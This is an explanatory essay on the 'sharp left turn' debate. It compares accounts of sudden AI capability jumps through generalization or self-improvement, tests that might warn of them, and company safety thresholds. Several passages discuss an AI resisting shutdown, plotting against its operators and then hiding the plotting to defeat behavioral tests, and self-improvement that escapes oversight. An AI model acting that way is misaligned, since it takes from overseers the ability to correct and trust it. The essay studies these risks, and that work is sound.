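Soares expects alignment not to generalize along with capability, because good thinking helps with almost any goal, while nothing comparable pulls a system's goals toward the ones its developers intended. A more capable system would also recognize that being shut down would interfere with its goals, which would undermine any willingness it had learned in training to accept a shutdown.

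In the post, Soares describes himself as "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it".

### The premises

Ordinary training can produce a sudden jump only if many fields share a core of thinking skills, training finds that core, and the core or its effects appear abruptly. The core must also work in fields that matter, such as biotechnology or AI research, not only in games and tests.

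The premise that a shared core exists comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written discussion of Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky points out that natural selection works by adding genes, and not too many of them. Yet people can do nuclear physics, metallurgy and a great deal else that chimpanzees can't. He concludes that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must be able to produce ability in many fields at once, including fields that had nothing to do with our ancestors' survival. At most, this shows that a shared core is possible, and it leaves open whether training a neural network would find one.

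Another argument for a core doesn't rely on evolution. A comment on Soares's post quotes Ronny Fernandez, who argues that the ideal way to reason and act has a short description, so it has many approximations and a broad search is likely to find one. Fernandez adds that a version real computers can run in a reasonable time may not be so simple, which weakens the argument.

*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) divides the scenario into claims that people can accept or reject separately. The central claim about ability is that an AI will perform well in many new fields without being tuned for them. Two optional claims add that its ability will spread to all these fields at the same time and that this will happen in a discrete transition. Only these optional claims turn broad ability into a jump. The remaining claims are that existing alignment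 techniques will fail during the transition and that people won't be able to intervene, because they either don't notice the transition or can't solve the problem in time.

Abilities that share an underlying structure needn't emerge at the same time, as another comment on Soares's post illustrates. Matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, so before the industrial revolution someone might have predicted that people who could harness huge amounts of energy would soon create huge amounts of matter. They can't, because creating one kilogram of matter takes at least as much energy as a one-gigawatt power station produces in almost three years. The commenter was asking why AI systems would become coherent in pursuing goals as early as they become superhuman at science. But the same doubt applies to any two abilities that share a structure, since one may need far more of it than the other.

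### A hundred fields

A simple example shows what a sudden jump requires. Suppose developers train a system in successive runs to master 100 fields. If every field needs its own skill and each run adds two skills, the system masters two more fields per run and finishes in run 50.

Now suppose that the system can learn only 20 of the fields separately, and the other 80 all need one shared component, which it learns in run 30. It masters the 20 separate fields in the first ten runs and makes no visible progress in the next nineteen. In run 30 it masters the other 80 all at once, which would have taken forty runs at the original pace.

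The jump disappears if the component improves gradually and different fields need different amounts of it. Suppose it goes from nothing to complete over runs 21 to 30, a tenth at a time, and the fields' requirements are evenly spread. Eight fields then open in each of those runs, four times the original pace. People would notice the change, but no single run would open most of the fields.

A component that improves gradually can still cause a jump if the fields require similar amounts of it. If all 80 fields need between 81% and 90% of the component, none opens in runs 21 to 28, and all open in run 29.

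Real fields probably also need some knowledge of their own. Suppose each of the 80 fields requires both the complete shared component and a separate skill, and the system still learns two skills per run. By run 30 it has learned the separate skills for 40 fields but hasn't been able to use them. When it completes the shared component, it becomes competent in those 40 fields at once, and then in two more with each run.

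| Fields mastered by the end of run | 10 | 20 | 25 | 29 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every field needs only its own skill | 20 | 40 | 50 | 58 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Shared component arrives in run 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Component improves gradually, requirements spread out | 20 | 20 | 60 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Component improves gradually, requirements close together | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
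| Shared component arrives in run 30, separate skills also needed | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 100 |

From run 30 onward, the bottom row matches the top one. The jump is large, but it only releases skills the system had already been accumulating, and progress then returns to its old pace.

A shared core therefore produces a jump only if it arrives abruptly or if many fields need similar amounts of it. The attractor well analogy doesn't establish either condition, since a ball rolling into a hollow passes through every point on the way down.

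Gradual learning could still look abrupt from outside, because training adjusts the weights in many small steps but most people see only the finished model. If a single training run were large enough, the component could develop steadily during that run, and the next model would seem to have acquired it all at once.

### How the missing piece might arrive

Krakovna and colleagues suggest several ways the change could be rapid. In each, a system improves continuously at many skills but can't make full use of them because it lacks one thing, as in the bottom row of the table. It might lack an understanding of its own situation, including how its training and deployment work, that would let it plan more effectively. It might also lack a better way to learn from low-quality data, or only the right input. A few examples in a prompt can reveal abilities that a language model already has, and some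 new situation might do the same on a larger scale.

They also propose ways for abilities to spread far beyond training, all of which involve learning or reasoning outside the training procedure. A system might write documents for itself and build on them, or have a memory that grows until it reaches a critical point. Training might replace a collection of tricks for particular fields with a general method of learning. Or the system might read an explanation of how to reason step by step, and then do a week's worth of thinking with the computing power it used to need for a day's worth.

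In these cases, the system would leave training good at learning but would still have to study bioengineering, perhaps very quickly. This makes the two accounts more similar, because an AI that builds up its own notes and methods is improving itself in a sense, even if it never changes its weights or code. If better methods helped it find still better ones, the reproduction number from the self-modification account would apply here too.

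### Pope's objection: culture caused the human jump

The case for a shared core relies on human evolution, but Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the jump in human capability differently. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die, and only slow genetic change carries over to the next generation. Culture let humans pass on part of what they had learned.

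Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in the culture. The estimate is based on a brain making two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Pope thinks that brains improved smoothly as they became larger or more efficient, and that the jump came when people found a way to pass on learning that had previously been lost with each generation.

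He argues that AI development has no comparable bottleneck. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than letting a system learn for billions of steps, deleting it, and making one small change to the design before starting again. They train each new model from scratch, but reusing the earlier work wouldn't help much, since each leading model uses far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as the one before it, all the previous models together would have used about 11% as much as the newest.

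Pope also cites experiments that placed one learning process inside another. One such method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner process than in the outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner computation and got about the same performance. This is modest evidence that a learner inside an AI system won't suddenly outpace the training procedure, although it comes from systems much weaker than the ones Soares has in mind.

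Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, through two kinds of feedback. AI systems could contribute to AI research, and progress would speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also seek out training data that gives them new abilities, for example by running biological experiments in very fast cycles. The first kind is self-modification in the broad sense. If Pope is right, the human example doesn't support generalization as the cause of a jump, but self-modification could still cause one.

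A commenter on Soares's post argues that although individual people can't redesign their minds, humanity as a whole did improve itself, through language, then writing, then widespread literacy. Each step increased what people could work out together. If this is right, humans are a poor choice for Soares's footnote, which uses them as an example of a jump without self-improvement.

In his review, Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, but objects that Pope covers only part of what makes culture work. Byrnes says progress depends on people generating and transmitting ideas, selecting the better ones, and continuing to build on those. Pope concentrates on transmission, which language models are already good at. Byrnes warns that without selection, a system left to itself can produce more and more nonsense.

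Byrnes illustrates selection with a group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data and no software to check their proofs, because they can judge which ideas make sense. The same judgment works in other fields, and it gets better with practice. For this reason he also rejects Pope's suggestion that the supply of new data would limit an AI's progress. Some scientists get far more out of each measurement than others, and it takes judgment to choose which experiments are worth doing.

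This reply describes the shared core more specifically, as the ability to generate, select and accumulate ideas in any field. An AI with that ability could go far beyond its training data. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that the publicly available models could not do this to any significant degree, partly because they didn't permanently revise what they knew when they noticed a mistake.

The reply gives less support to an abrupt arrival. Byrnes expects some future advance to bring all three abilities together, but he would bet on a transition "more gradual than literally a single run", perhaps lasting a couple of years.

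### Christiano's objection: usefulness will arrive gradually

Christiano accepts that humans are far more capable than chimpanzees but doubts that AI will show a similar gap. In the passages of *Takeoff Speeds* that appear in Yudkowsky and Christiano, he argues that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution never optimized them to be useful. A process can improve steadily on the measure it optimizes while other measures change abruptly. AI developers do optimize for usefulness, so Christiano expects it to rise much more evenly.

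*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, restates this as two claims: that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favored the ability to accumulate culture all along, and that AI developers will continually favor whatever makes their systems more capable.

Christiano makes the same argument about a generality threshold, a level of general thinking past which a system can master many new fields at once. If general thinking is very valuable, developers will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it as early as possible. The first general systems would therefore be weak, and later ones would improve on them. In the 100-fields example, developers would sell products based on the shared component when it was only a tenth complete.

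Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, adds that AI systems don't have to handle one drastic change from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training them as their abilities increase. He finds Yudkowsky's claims about hard thresholds even less plausible than those about speed. Even so, he thinks AI will probably go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognizable within years, and possibly within months.

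Soares had often heard a version of this objection, in which some larger organization would already have an AI slightly worse at biotechnology. He replied that humans had sharply changed the trends in measures such as airspeed and carrying capacity, then declined to argue the point further.

In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said it was "very plausibly true" that the first AI with general abilities would be weaker than a human. But he said developers could then run it with a hundred times more computing power, and he saw no reason why it would have to take years to become dangerous.

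He also denied that similar designs must have similar effects. Chimpanzees share most of our brain machinery, but none has built a spaceship that gets a tenth of the way to the moon. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little to the AI technology it relied on, yet it broke the trend in Go performance.

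These cases show that a small change in design can have a large effect, but not how often this happens. Yudkowsky chose them because they fit his argument, while AI Impacts judged that large jumps are rare across technologies.

Christiano's argument also has a gap, because developers can improve general thinking in small steps only if partial versions of it are useful. Yudkowsky notes that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not machines that flew 80% slower. If general thinking is like flight in this way, even strong demand won't create a market for an incomplete version.

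The disagreement is therefore about whether general thinking becomes useful bit by bit or only when it is nearly complete. Experiments on transfer between fields may help settle this. In 2021, Yudkowsky conceded that neural networks might follow a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did, because they learn shallow patterns across many fields from enormous datasets. He still thought that a deeper kind of generality existed and that AI developers could come across it at any time.

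### Byrnes's variant: an undiscovered learning method

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects a sharp jump but doesn't think training today's large language models will produce it. He believes a simpler and much more powerful learning method remains undiscovered and will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

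Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units. No one has worked out how it operates. People with this one brain design invented farming, science and computers, and a person can learn to control an unfamiliar kind of remote-operated robot within a few hours. He expects a future AI design to be equally versatile, so each new job won't need its own research project.

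This variant also assumes a shared core, but not that ordinary training finds it. Researchers would first have to discover a new method. Byrnes guesses that after that, going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. He estimates the calendar time at zero to two years, where zero means that a single training run produces both. Such a run might last a couple of weeks and use a thousandth of the computing power that developers used to train language models in 2022.

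Byrnes's scenario doesn't need recursive self-improvement because it requires so little research. He borrows a rough formula from Bostrom, in which the speed of progress is the effort people put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. A gap of 30 person-years would take a team of 15 people two years. According to Byrnes, the forecast *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Even one million would take 10,000 researchers a century, so that forecast can have a takeoff lasting months only if AI does most of the research. In Byrnes's scenario, AI might help near the end, but that would only shorten an already brief takeoff.

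Byrnes expects so little work between the first impressive results and superintelligence because he thinks a system that had to work things out for itself would stay unimpressive for much longer than language models did. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, but he thinks imitation is naturally limited to what people already know. He compares the self-taught system to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player, but little more to go far beyond it.

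One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier. He names a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin, but relies mainly on the brain as proof that an undiscovered method exists. The brain is weaker evidence that the method is easy to build or improve.

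Byrnes also considers a reply in the style of Christiano. Developers could use an AI's advantages over people, such as its speed, its size and the ease of copying it, early on to make up for its weaknesses, instead of adding them all after it reached human level, and this would smooth out the jump. Byrnes answers that a gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck that allows impressive results but still prevents superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. In July 2026 he added that to the extent language models have improved through a long series of small advances, this reflects their reliance on data and computing power, which a brain-like method would not share. That may be true, but it is hard to rule out bottlenecks in a method that no one has discovered.

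## Which would come first, and what would be seen beforehand?

In 2022, Soares and Christiano debated in a comment thread whether AI would run into thresholds at all. Soares named two candidates: the level of thinking that humans reached and chimpanzees didn't, and the level at which a particular AI could start improving itself recursively. He wrote that the lower one is what matters, because a steadily improving AI reaches it first. He added that there might be other thresholds nobody can foresee.

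Soares thought that self-improvement might have the lower threshold in a small, clean program, but that developers weren't heading toward programs of that kind. He expected self-improvement to be harder to start in a huge, opaque network. Soares and Bensinger write in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* that a sufficiently "kludgy" AI might master nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone before it could make sense of its own mind.

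To use invented numbers, suppose the human threshold is 100 on some scale of ability. If a clean program can start improving itself at 60, the self-improvement loop comes first. If an opaque network can't do so until 150, general thinking comes first, and the system may become dangerous long before the loop begins.

### Does opacity delay self-improvement?

An AI that can build a successor doesn't have to edit itself. Human researchers already build better models without understanding the weights. They change the training data, the network design or the rewards, train a new model, test it, and keep the changes that help.

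In the invented example, the threshold of 150 would then apply only to an AI that edits its own network. The threshold for training a successor would be roughly the level of human AI researchers. If that were 90, the loop would come first after all. But it might instead be so close to 100 that the order hardly mattered, since doing research from start to finish probably takes much of the general thinking that separates humans from chimpanzees.

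Opacity would still make each round longer, and it could also make an AI reluctant to start, because an AI with goals of its own couldn't easily check whether a successor would share them. In 2021, Yudkowsky imagined someone with the mathematician John von Neumann's ability and access to his own source code. He thought such a person could very likely improve himself to far beyond human level, but might hold back for fear of damaging his own goals. An AI made of parts it could test separately might find self-modification easier, and might even begin while still below human level.

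*What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* concludes from this problem that AI systems able to build successors might help people solve alignment first, since a misaligned successor would threaten those systems too. This assumes the systems care about their own survival. Their concern would delay the loop only if they refused to do research on successors or persuaded people to wait.

The opacity argument is therefore good evidence against an AI directly editing its own weights, but only weak evidence against AI-run research. Soares didn't rule out either. His median guess was that self-modification would play some part, and that if it didn't, the reason would probably be that the AI's mind was too messy for the gains to be worth the effort.

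### What counts as self-modification?

Between ordinary training and an AI that edits its own weights, there are several intermediate cases:

| Case | What changes | Who or what changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | The model's weights | A training program that people wrote |
| Learning within a conversation | The text the model is working from | The user and the model |
| Stored notes and tools | Files and software outside the network | The AI |
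| Choosing training data | The weights, in a later round of training | A training program, using material the AI chose |
| AI-run research | The design and weights of a successor | AI researchers, using a training program |
| Direct editing | The AI's own weights | The AI |

Only direct editing closely resembles the seed AI of 2008. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison defines recursive self-improvement more loosely, as AI systems helping to train their successors, and he applies the term to OpenAI's use of coding agents in its own research (Willison, 2026). *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) begins its history of self-improving AI with the learning of weights. If learning weights counts, every neural network improves itself, and the self-modification and generalization accounts can't be told apart.

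*What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes "easy" from "hard" self-improvement. GPT-5 training GPT-6 would be easy. In the hard form, GPT-5 would turn itself into a different kind of system without losing anything stored in its weights. The post suggests this may be impossible for neural networks. A commenter replied that there is a continuum between the two, and gave the example of Claude Code, a programming tool that writes most of the code used to improve it.

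For the dispute about takeoff, a case should count as self-modification if the AI makes a lasting change that helps it or its successor make the next such change. Learning within a conversation doesn't qualify, because the model starts the next conversation without it. Stored notes qualify only if they help in this way, so a list of customers' names doesn't qualify, but a record of failed experiments might. A tool that the AI uses to build better tools might also qualify.

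People have built up knowledge in this way while their brains have stayed basically the same. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes calls this ability "autonomous learning" and distinguishes it from larger training runs and from automated AI research.

Choosing training data also qualifies when a better model makes better choices. This can happen unplanned in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its actions, because the system's actions affect which situations it encounters next and therefore which habits the training strengthens. *Research agenda supervising AIs improving AIs* tentatively argues that improvement through data is riskier than improvement through training algorithms, because current models get most of their behavior from their data. New data can change a model's values as well as make it more capable, while a new algorithm usually makes it more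 capable without changing its values.

AI-run research also counts as self-modification, even if each AI works only on its successor. The definition matters because, under a strict one, almost any jump by neural networks would count as generalization, since they don't edit themselves. With a very loose one, any general system that took useful notes would count as self-modifying. People on both sides could then claim the same event as evidence.

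Suppose AI agents choose the training data for a new model, and the model turns out to have mastered thirty unfamiliar fields. Calling this "self-modification" doesn't establish what caused the jump. Training a similar model on data that people chose would be more informative. If that model also mastered the thirty fields, the agents' contribution wasn't necessary. If it mastered only two, the agents' work was probably the main cause.

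### Three orders of events

In Soares's preferred order, ordinary training first produces a model that can work in many new fields, including AI research. The model, or many copies of it, then starts improving AI. Generalization would cause the first jump, and self-modification would extend it. Yudkowsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, described a similar sequence in 2021 as a slide, an edge and a fall. On the slide, a system gets much better just from more training or computing power. If it slides far enough, it goes over the edge and improves itself to superintelligence. Yudkowsky stressed that these are separate claims, because a system could slide some distance without reaching the edge.

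Narrow skill at AI research could also come first. Developers can train models on programming and on experiments with measurable results, so an AI might become an excellent AI researcher while remaining poor at biology or business. It could then help find whatever general thinking requires. In the earlier example of 100 fields, the shared component arrived in run 30, which would take 15 years at one run every six months. If AI-run research cut the time for each run after the tenth to a quarter, the component would arrive after seven and a half years. The jump would then come early because of self-modification and reach many fields at once because of generalization.

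This order requires AI research to be a fairly self-contained skill. A participant in the 2022 exchange doubted that any science is self-contained, arguing that an AI able to do one would have the machinery for all the others. They said they would be extremely surprised by a method that could produce a human-level astrophysicist but not a human-level biochemist. If the same is true of AI research, an AI that could do all of it would already be general. But an AI could speed up AI research without being able to do all of it, so a weaker version of this order is still possible.

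Christiano expects general thinking and self-improvement to develop together, with no distinct moment when either begins. In his view, AI will get better at programming at roughly the same pace as at other work and will gradually take over research.

Christiano's picture depends on weaker models being able to do useful intermediate research tasks. Another commenter thought this might not hold even if the underlying trend was smooth, because language models had gained some abilities abruptly as they grew. A model that couldn't combine two fields into a useful research paper might be followed by one that produced five good ideas, with no partly capable model in between.

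### What tests should show

The two accounts predict different results, particularly outside the fields that developers train for:

| | Self-modification | Generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | AI does a growing share of AI research, and taking it away would slow progress more each year | Progress looks ordinary, and models remain weak in fields far from their training |
| During the jump | New versions arrive faster or improve more, without matching growth in staff or chips | A new model improves in many untrained fields at about the same time |
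| After the jump | Progress slows again if people take back the research | The model keeps its new abilities whoever does the research, and later progress may return to its old pace |

The most direct test of self-modification is to compare the progress of two similar teams, one working with AI help and one without. To test generalization, developers could leave whole fields out of training and test each new model in them. They would have to check that the training data contained no close equivalent, since a model that had practiced on similar problems would seem to generalize more than it did.

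If generality came first and self-improvement followed within weeks, both sets of signs would appear almost together. Researchers could then tell the order only by testing the first general model before it had contributed to any research.

Tests of alignment would be less useful for anticipating a jump. Soares expects models to do better and better on such tests before the sharp left turn, which he thinks will create a false sense of security. Yudkowsky suggested in 2021 that a system might visibly plot against its operators before it realized it should hide the plotting. The signs would then disappear, and the operators might conclude that their latest safety training had worked. Operators therefore couldn't tell from behavioral tests alone whether a sudden improvement came from better alignment or from concealment.

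### Perez and Nanda's case for early warning

The AI researchers Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda argued in 2022 that people may be able to see sharp left turns coming. Their evidence came from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. On seven of the tasks, accuracy stayed low as models got larger and then rose sharply. But BIG-bench's creators also measured the probability that models gave to the right answer, and on a logarithmic scale it had been rising smoothly all along.

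Suppose four successive models give the right answer a probability of one in a million, one in ten thousand, one in a hundred, and nearly one. Each probability is about a hundred times higher than the one before. On a test of 100 questions, the models would get about 0, 0, 1 and 100 right. Someone who saw only the scores would think capability had jumped suddenly with the fourth model.

A task with many steps can have the same effect. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a 20-step task about 1% of the time. Its success rate on the whole task rises to 12% at 90% per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%.

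Perez and Nanda hoped that similar measurements could reveal a growing tendency toward deception or power-seeking before a model could act on it successfully. They later clarified that they meant predicting whether such behavior would appear, rather than exactly when.

One commenter objected that the smooth curves all came from tasks on which accuracy jumped. If tasks on which accuracy never improved had equally smooth curves, the curves wouldn't help anyone tell the two kinds of task apart. The commenter also pointed out that a network's internal workings sometimes change abruptly during training while its overall error barely changes. Nanda expected such internal changes to be important, and cited his own research on them.

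A rising curve can also mislead. In one set of results, larger models gave higher probabilities to both right and wrong answers, and the two probabilities separated only once training used more than about 10²² operations. Similarly, a model might seem to be getting closer to deception when it was just getting better at producing coherent text.

Another commenter argued that using the method to measure a chimpanzee's chance of inventing algebra would have given a probability close to zero, even though a closely related species eventually invented it. This is a serious problem for predicting generalization, because testers have to know in advance what to measure and need a scale that shows partial progress.

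*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a way to predict when some abilities will appear. The researchers fine-tuned weaker models on school mathematics problems, meaning they gave them extra training on examples of that task. The ability then appeared at a lower level of general capability than when the models were only prompted. The researchers use this shift to predict when stronger models will manage the task without fine-tuning. The method works for tasks that researchers have already identified and have examples of. A general way of thinking that no one has isolated is harder to fine-tune for, though testers could try the method on many fields the models weren't trained in and see whether the predicted dates cluster.

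How useful a warning is depends on when the change happens. According to *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens*, a turn in weak models would let researchers run experiments on failures such as deception, while one near human level would be much more dangerous. A commenter replied that researchers could probably contain and study even a human-level AI in a well-constructed simulation. That would help only if they suspected a turn before they gave the system access to the outside world.

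### Soares on whether the view is testable

Soares anticipated the charge that no evidence could count against his view, and he listed in advance some results that wouldn't reassure him, such as language models answering moral questions as well as they answer other questions. He conceded that his view has the "inconvenient property" that people who doubt it now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence he expects is already available.

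He said three things could change his mind. The first was a better technical understanding of intelligence, which could undermine his model. The second was AI passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he couldn't specify the levels and only hoped to recognize them. The third was AI reaching full superintelligence without a sharp left turn, which would convince him, but too late to be useful.

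This answer shows that the view isn't strictly untestable, but it gives critics very little to check. Christiano complained that nothing seemed to contradict Soares's model "until the end of days". If so, he said, Soares could reasonably keep it, but other people had no reason to find it persuasive. Soares replied that each day's evidence slightly favored Christiano, who had predicted each small step more confidently, but he didn't think the difference was large.

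Soares doubted that language models could get all the way to automated programming, and said he would be surprised if tools like GitHub's Copilot improved smoothly until they could build something as complex as Twitter without help. Willison describes 2026 as the year programming agents took off at OpenAI, so Soares's prediction now looks much less likely to hold. If it fails, that would count against his view of language models more than against the possibility of a generality threshold.

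### What the companies' safety frameworks would detect

The leading AI companies have frameworks that set levels of ability at which they promise extra precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated research, which applies if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also applies if AI progress could become twice as fast as it would have been without significant AI contributions, with automated research a plausible cause of much of the increase.

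Under the policy, twice as fast means two years of normal progress in one year. If developers normally gain threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain. That is much harder to reach than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

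The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar threshold. AI self-improvement becomes "Critical" if a model is a superhuman research scientist, or if a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this continues for several months. A model at the lower "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had thresholds for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress or fully automates the work of the company's AI research teams.

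These thresholds fit the self-modification account well, since they measure either the ability to do AI research or its effect on the pace of progress. They can also give warning before the jump. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met its threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had judged, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

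Even with good access, it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Outside checks have also been uneven. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement.

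A jump from generalization might not trigger Anthropic's condition about the pace of progress. Suppose human researchers trained a model in the usual way and it brought two years' progress in one. The condition wouldn't apply, because automated research hadn't caused the increase. The condition about replacing researchers would apply if the new abilities included AI research, but only once the model existed and someone had tested it. The policy's broader category also covers research in energy, robotics and weapons, but Anthropic says its evaluations will focus on AI research for now, so they might not detect a model whose new abilities appeared first in robotics.

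Thresholds for particular dangers could still detect such a model, whatever had caused the jump. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in a new model, after rating earlier ones no higher than High. But someone has to have chosen the right field to test beforehand, and a system that became capable in many fields at once might be dangerous in one that no one had chosen.

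The frameworks also depend on how much a model can change between tests. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a sixfold increase in scale made a model dangerous. In 2024, the company admitted that it couldn't predict such margins confidently and had relied partly on rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its safety case that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Testing partly trained models in fields outside their training would reduce how much a model could change unnoticed between tests.

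## Did its proponents drop self-modification, and did they say so?

Yudkowsky's 2008 case for a sudden jump relied mainly on self-improvement, while Soares's 2022 case relied on general thinking skills and dealt with self-improvement in a footnote. The two worked at the same institute and published a book together in 2025, so readers may reasonably ask whether they dropped the earlier premise.

Whether proponents dropped self-modification depends on what they used the idea for. Yudkowsky's institute once planned to build a self-improving AI, and he expected the first very powerful AI to be self-improving. He also used self-improvement to argue that AI wouldn't stop near the human level. He could give up the plan or the forecast and still keep the argument.

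### The plan, the debate and the basement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and changed its name after holding its last Singularity Summit, a yearly conference, in 2012. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, one of its early projects was Flare, a programming language meant to help people create a superhuman AI.

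On its website around 2006, the institute described its long-term mission as research on "Friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that are good for people, followed by the "direct implementation of the Singularity". It was looking for money to start a project "to create recursively self-improving AI that displays true general cognition". That phrase already combines self-improvement with the ability to think about anything. Around the same time, Yudkowsky called recursive self-improvement "the obvious reason" to suspect that an AI's intelligence might rise extremely fast.

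In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky ranked self-improvement as the biggest factor behind a sudden takeoff but "nowhere near being the only such factor". He wrote that the arrival of human intelligence was a break with the past even without self-improvement. The gap between humans and chimpanzees suggested to him that general intelligence might have a threshold, much as adding the last gear can make a machine far more powerful.

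Yudkowsky wrote that the comparison between humans and chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a threshold, because the two separated long enough ago for many complex adaptations to accumulate, and the human advantage might be the sum of them. On the other hand, the anatomy of the two brains hasn't diverged very much, and human tools became much more sophisticated fairly suddenly, a few tens of thousands of years ago. He also allowed that the comparison might not apply to AI that people program. If the decisive change in our ancestors was in motivation, such as more curiosity, he wouldn't expect the same jump in AI development.

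Another factor on his list needed no self-improvement either. A processor of the time could perform about two billion sequential steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. If researchers worked out how to use such hardware for thinking, high-quality thought would suddenly run at computer speed.

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated again in person in 2011, and their book includes a transcript. Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to picture the future as "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed from someone else. A team much like the AI teams of the day would find some deep new insights and add them to what other scientists had published. It would then work in its basement until it had an AI "smart enough to reprogram itself", and the intelligence explosion would follow.

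As in 2008, human insight produces the general intelligence, and self-modification then increases its capability. Yudkowsky was still saying that an AI would probably reprogram itself.

### AlphaGo Zero

The emphasis changed publicly in October 2017, after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had started from records of human games and used separate neural networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned only by playing against itself. It was superhuman after three days and became the strongest version up to that time.

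In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky wrote that most of his argument against Hanson had been about self-improvement. He then pointed out that, within two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Developers had achieved this by improving and simplifying the design. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

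Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and specialized components from many companies to matter more than a system's basic design, but AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Yudkowsky admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress, but he said he had erred by not being extreme enough.

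Hanson replied that one capable system built mainly around one simple tool is not, by itself, much evidence about how complex a broadly capable system has to be. This objection is fair, since Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and an unlimited supply of practice games, and Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo was not a general AI. A participant in a later discussion pointed out that Go was not a competitive industry. Christiano thinks large jumps are more likely where few people are trying hard, but many companies are trying to build general AI.

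AlphaGo Zero has another problem as an example of a jump without self-improvement. As the program got better, so did the practice games it learned from. Commenters on Soares's 2022 post noticed that this looks like a form of recursive self-improvement, although the program improved only its training material. It never got better at designing learning programs, the ability the 2008 argument was about. But this feedback loop counts as self-modification under the broad definition, and it was part of the reason AlphaGo Zero improved so quickly.

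### "Capability gain"

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, argued in an essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky responded in December 2017 in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. He accepted Chollet's description of a seed AI as more or less what he had meant in 1998, but wrote that he would now talk instead about "capability gain", or how a thinking system's power grows with more resources and further optimization. He called recursive self-improvement "only one input" to that question.

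This is the clearest statement of the change. A system can gain capability by rewriting itself, but also because it runs on more chips, trains for longer, or gets a better design from its developers. The broader question fit the evidence of 2017 better than the idea of a seed AI did. It is also easier to be right about, because almost any fast progress in AI is a capability gain.
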